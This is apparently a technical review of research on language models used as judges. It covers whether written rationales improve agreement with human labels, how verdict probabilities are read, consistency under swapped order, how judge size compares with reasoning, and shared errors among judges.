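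Where possible, the researchers gave the models the same instructions as the human annotators. In the standard prompt, they also told the models not to explain their answers. In the alternative, they told the models to think step by step and end with one of the permitted labels. Nine models judged the datasets under both prompts. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa over 17 sets of category labels and the average Spearman correlation over 15 sets of scores, with each set weighted equally. The last column shows LLMBar-adversarial, one of the 17. In each of its pairs, one response follows the instruction and the other is superficially more appealing.

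| Judge | Category labels: direct → with rationale | Scores: direct → with rationale | LLMBar-adversarial: direct → with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.06 → −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.27 → 0.31 | −0.18 → −0.30 |
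| Mistral 7B | 0.16 → 0.11 | 0.33 → 0.31 | −0.20 → −0.29 |
| Command R | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.27 | −0.20 → −0.25 |
| Starling 7B | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.26 | −0.12 → −0.25 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.09 → 0.08 | −0.10 → −0.05 |

Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that rationales do not reliably improve agreement. On category labels, average agreement fell for eight of the nine judges. On scores, most of the changes were small. GPT-4o's correlation rose on only one of the 15 sets, a set of summary ratings. That gain is doubtful because about 13% of its answers there were invalid under the standard prompt, and the researchers replaced them with random ones. Starling's large gain on scores may have a similar cause, since it gave a valid answer only about 70% of the time under that prompt.

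LLMBar-adversarial is the exception. All three of the strongest judges improved on it when asked to explain themselves, while five of the other six got worse. Assuming the better response appears in each position half the time, accuracy rose from about 73% to 96% for Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 41% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was already choosing the decoy more often than not. This is likely because writing an explanation helps a strong judge detect that the attractive response ignores the instruction, while a weak judge writes about what makes that response attractive. The gain for Llama 3.1 70B is so much larger than GPT-4o's that the result should be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

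Some of the losses on category labels probably have little to do with reasoning ability. In one dataset, judges give yes/no answers about written reasoning on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o's kappa there fell from 0.16 to −0.29, and five other judges ended between −0.23 and −0.30. A kappa that far below zero means a judge picks the wrong label more often than it would by chance. All six judges did this on the same questions, so the new prompt may have changed how they interpreted the labels. On the same dataset's graded questions, GPT-4o's correlation stayed at 0.57.

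The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers ran the proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, without rationales in June 2024 and with them between October and December, so the providers could have changed the models in between. They also tested GPT-4o with rationales on only a tenth of one large grammar dataset, which accounts for about two thirds of GPT-4o's fall in average kappa. Neither problem affects the open models, whose results are just as mixed.

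### Close comparisons and consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested newer judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their benchmark, SAGE, measures whether a judge contradicts itself, without using human labels. It is based on the principle that a good judge should not change its preference when two answers swap places.

SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of clearly different ability. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are usually close in quality. Human experts took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare an easy pair and 10.4 to compare a hard one. Each judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders and may declare a tie. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The second is the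 number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking.

In the main experiment, the judges gave an explanation before each verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated the experiment but asked only for the verdict. The table shows the share of conflicting pairs for nine of the thirteen judges, so a rise means that the judge did worse without the explanation.

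| Judge | Easy set: with explanation → without | Hard set: with explanation → without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% → 10.6% | 33.1% → 35.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% → 15.2% | 43.6% → 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% → 12.9% | 38.8% → 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
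| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% → 19.1% | 41.5% → 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

On the easy set, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent when they didn't explain their judgments. On the hard set, seven did, and the other six became slightly or much more consistent. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to ability, because weaker judges lost the most consistency and some of the best held steady or improved. GPT-4o mini is a clear exception, since it is not a top model but was more consistent without explanations on both sets. The Qwen3 models are another, since Qwen3-4B barely changed while the larger Qwen3-30B became far less consistent on the hard set.

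Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement may also hold steady because it is a thinking model, so it may still reason before it answers even when the prompt forbids an explanation.

The mathematics questions are more informative than the overall scores. On the easy set, removing the explanation made twelve of the thirteen judges less consistent on mathematics, as one would expect if some answers are wrong and the judge has to identify them. On the hard set, removing it made nine of the thirteen more consistent. If Gemini 2.5 Flash got a problem right six times, there may be little reason to prefer any of its answers. A judge that answers immediately might call a tie in both orders, which SAGE counts as consistent, but one that has to write an explanation may find some small point in favor of whichever answer it considers first. The rate of ties under each prompt would show whether this happened.

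Judges can also be inconsistent because each new explanation can use new criteria. A judge may reward detail when it compares answers A and B, then reward brevity when it compares B and C. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference". When they had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%. Adding discussion by having several copies of Qwen3-4B debate the answers instead raised the model's rate of conflicting verdicts on the easy set from 12.9% to 33.4%.

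Consistency is useful evidence about a judge, but a consistent judge may still disagree with people. For example, a judge that calls every pair a tie never contradicts itself. Across the thirteen judges, the share of conflicting pairs correlates with the error rate on labeled benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for LLMBar-adversarial and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. Better judges therefore tend to be more consistent, but this doesn't show that a prompt which makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

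Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, and explaining its verdicts made it more consistent in one but reduced its agreement with human labels in the other. With an explanation, its conflicting verdicts on SAGE's easy set fell from 36.4% to 22.1%. But on LLMBar-adversarial, where Bavaresco and colleagues checked its choices against human labels, a rationale lowered its kappa from −0.18 to −0.30. The prompts and questions differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, asking a weak judge to explain itself can make it settle more firmly on a wrong answer. Anyone who adds a request for a rationale to a judge's prompt therefore needs to compare both versions against human labels from the intended task, including some pairs in which the worse response looks better.

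## How a written rationale changes the judge's probabilities

When a judge writes a rationale before its verdict, its probabilities usually concentrate on one option. How much this matters depends on how the developer turns the probabilities into a preference.

### Two ways to read a verdict

The usual method is to take the most probable token, called the mode, which is what a model prints under greedy decoding. The alternative is the mean, which weights each possible score by its probability. For a scale from 1 to K,

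mode = argmaxₖ P(k)

mean = Σₖ k · P(k)

Suppose that a judge scores two responses separately on a scale from 1 to 9, with these probabilities:

| Response | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.45 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 7 | 7.10 |

The mode gives a tie, while the mean favors A. The judge gave an 8 a much higher probability for A than for B, and the mode discards this difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason a judge's scores can conflict with its own head-to-head comparisons. The mean produces far fewer ties, but it also loses some information, since a response certain to get a 7 has the same mean as one equally likely to get a 6 or an 8.

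Now suppose that the judge first writes a rationale for each response, describes both as good but unremarkable, and then assigns a probability of 0.99 to 7 and 0.01 to 8 for both. Both means are 7.01, so the difference between A and B disappears. If the rationale instead identified a real strength in A, the judge might move nearly all of A's probability to 8, which would widen the gap. A narrower distribution therefore reduces accuracy only when the lost uncertainty contained useful information.

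A little probability theory explains why one rationale tends to narrow the distribution. A judge could write many different rationales, r, for the same response. Its overall uncertainty about the score, k, has two parts:

Var(k) = E[Var(k | r)] + Var(E[k | r])

The judge's uncertainty about a score has two parts, the doubt that remains after it writes a particular rationale and the variation between rationales. Suppose that 55% of the rationales the judge might write for response A lead it to put all its probability on a score of 7, and 45% lead it to put all its probability on 8. The mean across rationales is 7.45, but any single rationale gives exactly 7 or exactly 8, with no sign that the other score was about as likely.

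### What happens when the judge skips the rationale

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode and the mean, with and without a rationale. The rationale was a short explanation generated by greedy decoding. Their judges were GPT-4o and three much smaller models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, an open model built for evaluating text. Each judge worked in three formats: scoring responses separately, scoring two responses in the same prompt, and choosing the better of two.

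The researchers used RewardBench, whose labels largely mark correctness, and MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences. They measured accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons where the human votes were unanimous, which leaves out the most contested cases. They counted a tie as half a correct answer. The table shows each judge's accuracy when it scored responses separately.

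| Judge | RewardBench, mode: with rationale → without | RewardBench, mean: with → without | MT-Bench, mode: with → without | MT-Bench, mean: with → without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% | 81.9% → 80.5% | 83.6% → 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% | 74.9% → 71.9% | 78.7% → 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% → 62.7% | 63.8% → 72.1% | 59.5% → 66.2% | 62.6% → 74.0% |
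| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% → 66.0% | 64.6% → 75.2% | 72.5% → 73.5% | 72.1% → 81.6% |

On RewardBench, leaving out the rationale raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. Switching from the mode to the mean raised accuracy by 2.3 points when the judge wrote a rationale and by 7.4 when it didn't. A study that uses only the printed score can therefore underrate a judge that answers directly.

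The small judges account for nearly all of this. Without a rationale, GPT-4o gained 0.6 points on RewardBench with the mean and did slightly worse in the other three comparisons. Similarly, Yamauchi and colleagues found that a rationale made almost no difference when they gave GPT-4o good criteria.

Wang and colleagues also report that with the mean, judges did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 cases. The cases cover four judges in both scoring formats, on RewardBench's four categories and MT-Bench. They are not independent, because they share judges and responses.

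Small judges that scored responses separately were more accurate without the rationale, even on RewardBench's mathematics and coding questions, where one might expect reasoning to help most. With the mean, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these questions rose from 70.2% to 81.9%, Mistral's from 67.2% to 77.5% and Prometheus's from 61.3% to 77.6%. The prompt asked for a short explanation rather than a worked solution, and a small judge that cannot find the error may praise both answers. GPT-4's earlier improvement in grading mathematics came from a different instruction, to solve the problem first.

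### How much the probabilities narrow

Wang and colleagues measured the spread of the verdict distribution for two of the judges. The table gives the average standard deviation, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Judge and format | RewardBench: with rationale → without | MT-Bench: with → without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 0.039 → 0.103 | 0.041 → 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, scores in one prompt | 0.042 → 0.066 | 0.038 → 0.064 |
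| GPT-4o, choice of the better | 0.002 → 0.065 | 0.012 → 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate scores | 0.060 → 0.101 | 0.068 → 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores in one prompt | 0.054 → 0.106 | 0.047 → 0.092 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice of the better | 0.215 → 0.318 | 0.186 → 0.331 |

A rationale reduces the spread in every case. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately, for example, a rationale cut the standard deviation from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the 9-point scale.

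But the amount of narrowing does not predict the loss of accuracy. In that format, a rationale reduced GPT-4o's spread by about 62% and its accuracy with the mean by 0.6 points, while it reduced Llama's spread by about 41% and its accuracy by 6.6 points. GPT-4o's explanations probably improved its judgments enough to make up for most of the lost detail.

The ties give better evidence that the lost uncertainty was useful. When Llama judged without a rationale, the mode gave both responses the same score on 35% of RewardBench pairs. The mean picked the better response on 69% of those pairs. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking these ties should add about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points, which is most of the 7.1-point gap between the mode and the mean. With a rationale, the small probabilities that remained were a poorer guide to the better response. The mode tied on only 27% of pairs,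 and the mean broke just 60% of those ties correctly. For GPT-4o, a rationale lowered the mean's accuracy on tied pairs from 72% to 64%.

A finer scale did not reduce ties between modes. When GPT-4o scored responses without a rationale, the modes tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs on a scale from 1 to 99, compared with 17% on the 9-point scale. One reason may be that GPT-4o strongly favors multiples of five.

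### When a small judge needs the rationale

Small judges do better with a rationale when they choose between two responses without scoring them. On MT-Bench, using the mean, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without a rationale, Mistral from 73.5% to 65.5%, and Llama from 80.0% to 76.5%. Without one, GPT-4o lost 1.4 points on MT-Bench but gained 1.9 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses demands more of a judge, so for small models the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of detail.

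Prometheus's accuracy of 33.4% with the direct prompt is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and a lack of reasoning should not by itself push accuracy that low. Prometheus was trained to write feedback before its verdict, so the direct prompt may have led it to misuse the verdict symbols. The 42-point fall is therefore a poor estimate of how much reasoning itself contributes.

These judges can also avoid the problem by scoring each response separately. When they did this without a rationale and used the mean, Prometheus reached 81.6% on MT-Bench, Llama 81.5% and Mistral 74.0%. Each did at least as well as when it wrote a rationale and chose between two responses.

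The verdict distribution is also useful when a judge's verdict changes after the responses swap places. The researchers gave Llama three options, including a tie, and asked for a rationale. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the two, but 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first, as Lee and colleagues did. Llama often favored the same position in both orders, but more strongly when the better response was in that position.

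A rationale can improve a judge's choices and still make its confidence less reliable. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on MT-Bench, a rationale raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%. But across all 1,814 comparisons, the mean squared error between its probabilities and the average human vote rose from 0.101 to 0.136. The judge became nearly certain even about pairs on which people disagreed. On RewardBench, a rationale also made GPT-4o's contradictions between the two response orders more extreme. The average difference between its verdicts stayed about the same, but the average squared difference more than doubled, from 0.037 to 0.083.

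Even without a rationale, the spread of the judge's probabilities is only a rough guide to human disagreement. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, its rank correlation with the spread of human votes was 0.24 to 0.27 without a rationale, depending on the format, and 0.19 to 0.21 with one. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges to reproduce the whole distribution of human ratings, rather than relying on an ordinary model's probabilities to match it.

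### Averaging over many rationales

If a single rationale doesn't show the variation between rationales, sampling several and averaging their verdict distributions should recover it. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries with PaLM 2 L. To get different rationales, they replaced greedy decoding with random sampling at various temperatures. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely.

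| Rationales per order | Temperature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (greedy) | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Agreement fell with each increase in temperature. The 5.2-point drop at the highest temperature is more than four standard errors, even if one treats the runs as separate samples of pairs. The 1.8-point drop at 0.3 could be noise on its own, but it fits the trend.

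Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling produces worse rationales than greedy decoding. In one of their examples, a Reddit user asks whether an adoption agency should refund the fee for kittens that arrived with a parasite. At temperature 1.0, the judge preferred the second summary partly because it supposedly named the parasite, Giardia, but only the first summary does. The researchers read other rationales but found no common pattern behind the lower agreement.

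The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of averaging from that of temperature, because it did not test a single rationale at a temperature above zero. But using 4 rationales instead of 16 changed agreement by no more than 0.4 points. If the sampled rationales had contained only random errors, averaging 16 should have canceled more of them than averaging 4. The small difference suggests that the rationales shared a bias or were uniformly less informative, which averaging cannot correct.

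Other researchers have had more success with repeated judgments. Bai and colleagues found a slight gain from averaging five rationales. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists sampling and voting among the standard ways to improve a judge by using more computation per verdict. DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained to write critiques, also improves with voting over several samples.

The studies may disagree partly because they extract the verdict differently. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) sampled one to five rationales from three trained judges. Two judges printed a whole-number score after each rationale, and their correlation with the reference scores rose as the researchers averaged more scores. The third already took the mean of its score probabilities, and its correlation hardly changed. Averaging several printed scores recovers some of the information lost by keeping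 only the most probable score. Lee and colleagues were already using probabilities, so they had less to gain.

### Training a judge to reason and score together

The third judge in that comparison was trained with a method that Chiang and colleagues designed to combine rationales with numerical scores. Developers ordinarily train a judge to predict the next token using a cross-entropy loss, which treats scores as unrelated symbols. If the correct score is 1, the loss penalizes a confident 5 no more than an equally confident 2.

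Regression-aware training uses the mean instead. It penalizes the squared distance between the judge's mean score and the correct score, y*, so a 5 costs much more than a 2. Chiang and colleagues add this penalty to the usual loss for learning to write the rationale, s, about an input, x:

loss = λ (Σₖ k · P(k | x, s) − y*)² − log P(s, y* | x)

The constant λ weights the first term, and the researchers mostly set it to 1. In tests, the judge writes one rationale and then reports its mean score.

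The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from rationales by GPT-4. It then writes its own rationales for the training examples, and the researchers pair these with the original scores. In the second stage, they start again with the untrained model and train it on these pairs. The second stage is necessary because a judge trained only on GPT-4's rationales does badly when it uses its own. After the first stage, the root-mean-square error on the training examples was 0.12 points when the judge read GPT-4's rationales but 0.63 when it read its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 both with the rationales used in training and with new ones.

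The researchers trained Mistral 7B on about 100,000 examples and tested it on four sets of scored responses. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores.

| Training and reading of the score | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, printed score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Squared error, mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Changing how the judge learned and reported its scores improved the correlation more than adding a rationale did. This change raised the correlation by 0.135 without a rationale and 0.093 with one, while the rationale raised it by 0.069 under ordinary training and 0.027 under regression-aware training. The rationale still helped under regression-aware training, so a judge can learn to reason without losing the benefit of using the mean. When the researchers skipped the second stage, however, the correlation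 was only 0.556, lower than with regression-aware training and no rationale.

The reference scores come from GPT-4, so these correlations measure how well the judge imitates GPT-4 rather than how well it agrees with people. *REAL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning by rewarding rationales that lead to accurate scores, so the judge can generate different lines of reasoning instead of copying a fixed set. A second term trains the numerical prediction directly.

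### Thinking models and hidden probabilities

It is not yet clear whether thinking models released in 2026 narrow their probabilities in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary models that wrote a short explanation. A thinking model has much more text in which to settle on a verdict, so its final probabilities are probably at least as narrow. But it may also check and revise its initial judgment, so its verdict may be better.

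*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives some evidence that reasoning helps a judge. On M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, a thinking model scored 84.45 and its non-thinking counterpart scored 75.57. But these scores measure accuracy, largely against correctness labels, and do not show how much useful uncertainty the reasoning removed.

Developers often cannot check a judge's probabilities, because many providers of proprietary models do not return them. Others return probabilities for only the most probable tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examines one commercial service that returns only the top 20. Twenty tokens are enough for a scale from 1 to 9 but not always for a longer one. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score from 1 to 99 without a rationale, the returned tokens covered about 88% of the probability on RewardBench. With a rationale, they covered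 over 99%, because the distribution was narrower.

Without probabilities, a developer can still estimate the mean by asking for several complete judgments and averaging the scores. This also captures the variation between rationales, which the probabilities after a single rationale do not. But it is expensive. For the two responses at the start of this section, with means of 7.45 and 7.10, the developer would need about 11 judgments of each before the expected difference reached two standard errors:

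2 × √((0.2475 + 0.09) / 11) ≈ 0.35

Here 0.2475 and 0.09 are the variances of the two scores. A judge that answers directly and returns its probabilities gives both means exactly, with one short call per response. Decision models, which return probabilities without writing any text, have the same advantage if their probabilities are well calibrated.

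## Larger judges, and whether reasoning can replace size

When Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM 2, agreement with people rose by about 15 points from the smallest judge to the largest, while asking for a rationale added about one point. But those rationales were only a few sentences long. A thinking model may write thousands of words before its verdict, and this can improve its accuracy much more. In one 2026 comparison, reasoning raised a judge with 4 billion parameters to about the accuracy of a leading commercial model that answered directly.

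### What size may add

A larger model has usually learned more facts. Suppose two answers disagree about whom Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon title. A judge that has learned it was Mark Philippoussis can settle the question, while one that has never seen the name can reason at length without finding it. Larger models can also solve harder problems, which helps them notice a wrong step in a proof, and they often handle long inputs better. Reasoning seems most likely to make up for small size when the judge has to solve a problem.

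Leaderboards can't isolate the effect of size, because they mix models from different developers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, concludes that size "isn't the determining factor", since the open judges that most resembled human raters had 30 to 72 billion parameters. This is weak evidence about size because the judges came from different families and the measure rewards being typical. A judge that agreed with people unusually often could rank lower than an average one.

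A model's parameter count can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so it has both a total size and a smaller active size. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, uses the total, which ranges from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion.

### Comparisons within one family

The cleanest comparisons hold the training method constant. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used the same procedure to train judges from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Scores rose steadily with size on RewardBench, JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RMB, another benchmark for reward models. On most of these benchmarks, the labels mark which answer is correct. Among judges that write out their verdicts, the larger ones were also less sensitive to deliberately introduced biases.

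Very small judges can fail almost completely. In *JudgeProfile*, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B chose the second response about 80% of the time when they compared two responses on a given quality, although the test balanced the order of the responses. *JudgeProfile* excluded both models from its main analysis. PaLM 2 XS had a similar bias toward the second position.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared judges of different sizes within three versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Each judge saw a trivia question, a list of accepted answers and another model's answer, and replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The task involves almost no taste, and individual human raters matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so human disagreement hardly limits the judges' scores. The table gives each judge's agreement with human verdicts as Scott's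 pi, which resembles Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two raters' combined use of each label.

| Judge family | 7B or 8B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 | 0.60 | not tested | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.78 | not tested | 0.88 |

The largest judge is the best in two of the three families, but training matters about as much as size. The 8B judge improved by 0.18 from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, while moving from 8B to 70B within Llama 3.1 added only 0.10. Llama 3.1 8B also did better than Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times as large.

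Llama 2 70B did worse than the 13B model largely because it was too lenient. Thakur and colleagues model each judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise answering "correct" at a fixed rate. They estimate this rate at 0.99 for Llama 2 70B and 0.87 for the 13B model. The larger judge even accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". This looks more like a tendency learned in training than a lack of ability.

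A small judge may still be good enough for ranking. Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66, yet it ranked the nine models whose answers it graded in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, the human-assigned scores of those models ranged from 56% to 91.5%, and models with closer scores would be harder to rank.

The effect of size is less consistent on a broader range of human labels. Bavaresco and colleagues tested two sizes of Mixtral, a family of mixture-of-experts models. The larger model had a higher average kappa on category labels (0.24 against 0.21) and a higher average rank correlation on scores (0.44 against 0.38). Two sets of translation ratings account for about 60% of the gain in correlation. On the other 13 sets of scores, the average gain was about 0.03, and correlation fell on four of them. The smaller Mixtral was better than GPT-4o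 at predicting which English sentences people had marked as acceptable, with a kappa of 0.55 against 0.34.

### Errors that capable judges share

If one large judge makes mistakes, a developer might ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is then right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 of cases, or about 90%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

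Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share mistakes. Simple agreement is misleading here, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and c_exp is the probability expected if they had the same accuracies but answered independently. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 75% of questions, κₚ is about 0.28, so they share more mistakes than chance would produce.

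The researchers then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

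This bias was weaker in larger judges but still present. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B. For Llama 3.1, it was 0.65 at 8B and 0.45 at 70B.

Better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, so replacing three weak judges with three strong ones should improve each vote but may make the votes less independent. The study used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, so the pattern may differ for preferences.

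There is some evidence of the same problem with preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026) records which of two chatbot answers containing advertising people prefer. Five leading judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed more with one another than with three other models. This alone doesn't prove that they share errors, since judges also agree when they are right. But a single Qwen3-8B judge trained on human preferences matched those preferences better than a majority vote of all eight models did.

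### Fourteen decision models against four generative judges

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, Scale AI, 2026) compared judges that reason with judges that cannot. It tested 14 decision models, the best known of which is TypeSafe's Jev. The generative judges were Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. All the judges received the same grading rules. The generative judges had to output only a verdict and a probability, so any reasoning took place before the visible answer.

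The study covers eleven benchmarks, and the table shows results from three of them, whose labels mostly mark correctness or whether a response follows instructions. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in this test and LLMBar has 419. RewardBench 2 has 300 questions with four answers each, so guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on the other two. The pairwise scores average each judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses, except for Qwen3.5-4B with thinking.

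| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% |
| Clef (27B) | 76.0% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (27B) | 81.1% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| DReX-Max (27B) | 83.7% | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| Jev 1.14 (size not published) | 82.3% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| *Generative judges, no reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
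| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| *Generative judges, with reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

Size alone is a poor guide to how well a judge performs. The three decision models with 27 billion parameters score from 64.0% to 88.3% on LLMBar, and one of them, Clef, scores lower than its 9B counterpart, Clef-flash (70.4%).

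Five decision models, including Jev and DReX-Max, were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five benchmarks that ask for the best response. Their scores ranged from 6.6 points below GPT-5.6's to 4.3 points above. The models may not be equally good, because tests of a few hundred items can easily miss a gap of several points. The other nine models did worse on at least one benchmark.

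In Kev, an open family of decision models built on Qwen3.5, increasing the size from 0.8B to 4B raised accuracy from 54.0% to 66.6% on JudgeBench, from 48.4% to 71.8% on LLMBar and from 32.7% to 57.3% on RewardBench 2. Going from 4B to 9B added at most 3 points on any of them. PaLM 2 also gained much more from its first increase in size than from its second.

Subramanian also tested the untrained 4B model that Kev-4B is based on. Decision training raised its accuracy on LLMBar from 49.9% to 71.8% but slightly lowered it on RewardBench 2. On LLMBar, training the 4B model had a far larger effect than doubling its size.

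### One small model with and without thinking

The most direct evidence that reasoning can replace size comes from Qwen3.5-4B, which can answer immediately or think first. Subramanian gave it 4,000 tokens to think. If it had not reached a verdict by then, Subramanian cut off its reasoning and made it answer, a technique called budget forcing.

Thinking raised the model's accuracy by 18.4 points on JudgeBench, 17.4 on LLMBar and 12.7 on RewardBench 2. With thinking, it scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%). The 0.4-point difference has an unpaired standard error of nearly 3 points, so either judge could be several points ahead. The improvement from thinking is more than five standard errors, far too large to be sampling error.

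But GPT-5.6 improves with reasoning too. The table shows its lead over Qwen3.5-4B when neither model reasons and when both do.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6's lead, neither reasons | GPT-5.6's lead, both reason |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 18.8 points | 9.1 points |
| LLMBar | 20.5 points | 4.9 points |
| RewardBench 2 | 10.4 points | 2.8 points |

Reasoning therefore closes between half and three quarters of the gap. The remaining lead is nearly four unpaired standard errors on JudgeBench and about two on LLMBar, and on RewardBench 2 it could be chance. This lead can't all be attributed to size, because the two models also differ in training.

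Subramanian concludes that a 4B decision model does badly on correctness mainly because it cannot reason, not because it is small. The evidence supports this for Kev-4B, since Qwen3.5-4B scored about the same on JudgeBench without thinking and far higher with it. This does not show that size stops mattering once a judge reasons, because GPT-5.6 with reasoning still did much better on the hardest of the three tests.

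The comparison is uneven because Subramanian ran the thinking version of Qwen3.5-4B in only one order, while the scores without thinking combine both. Using single calls for both versions lowers the JudgeBench score without thinking to 62.9%, which makes the gain 21.1 points. Testing only one order also leaves open whether thinking fixed the model's position bias. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-4B changed 43.1% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the responses swapped places. Thinking probably lowers that rate, since GPT-5.6's fell from 9.7% to 1.4% with reasoning, but no one has measured it for the small model.

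Qwen3.5-4B also often ran out of tokens, which forced a verdict on 63% of JudgeBench items, 26% of LLMBar items and 42% of RewardBench 2 items. On LLMBar, forced verdicts were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the others, but on JudgeBench the difference was only about 3 points. A larger budget might therefore raise the scores, although the model probably runs out of tokens most often on the hardest items, where it would make more mistakes anyway.

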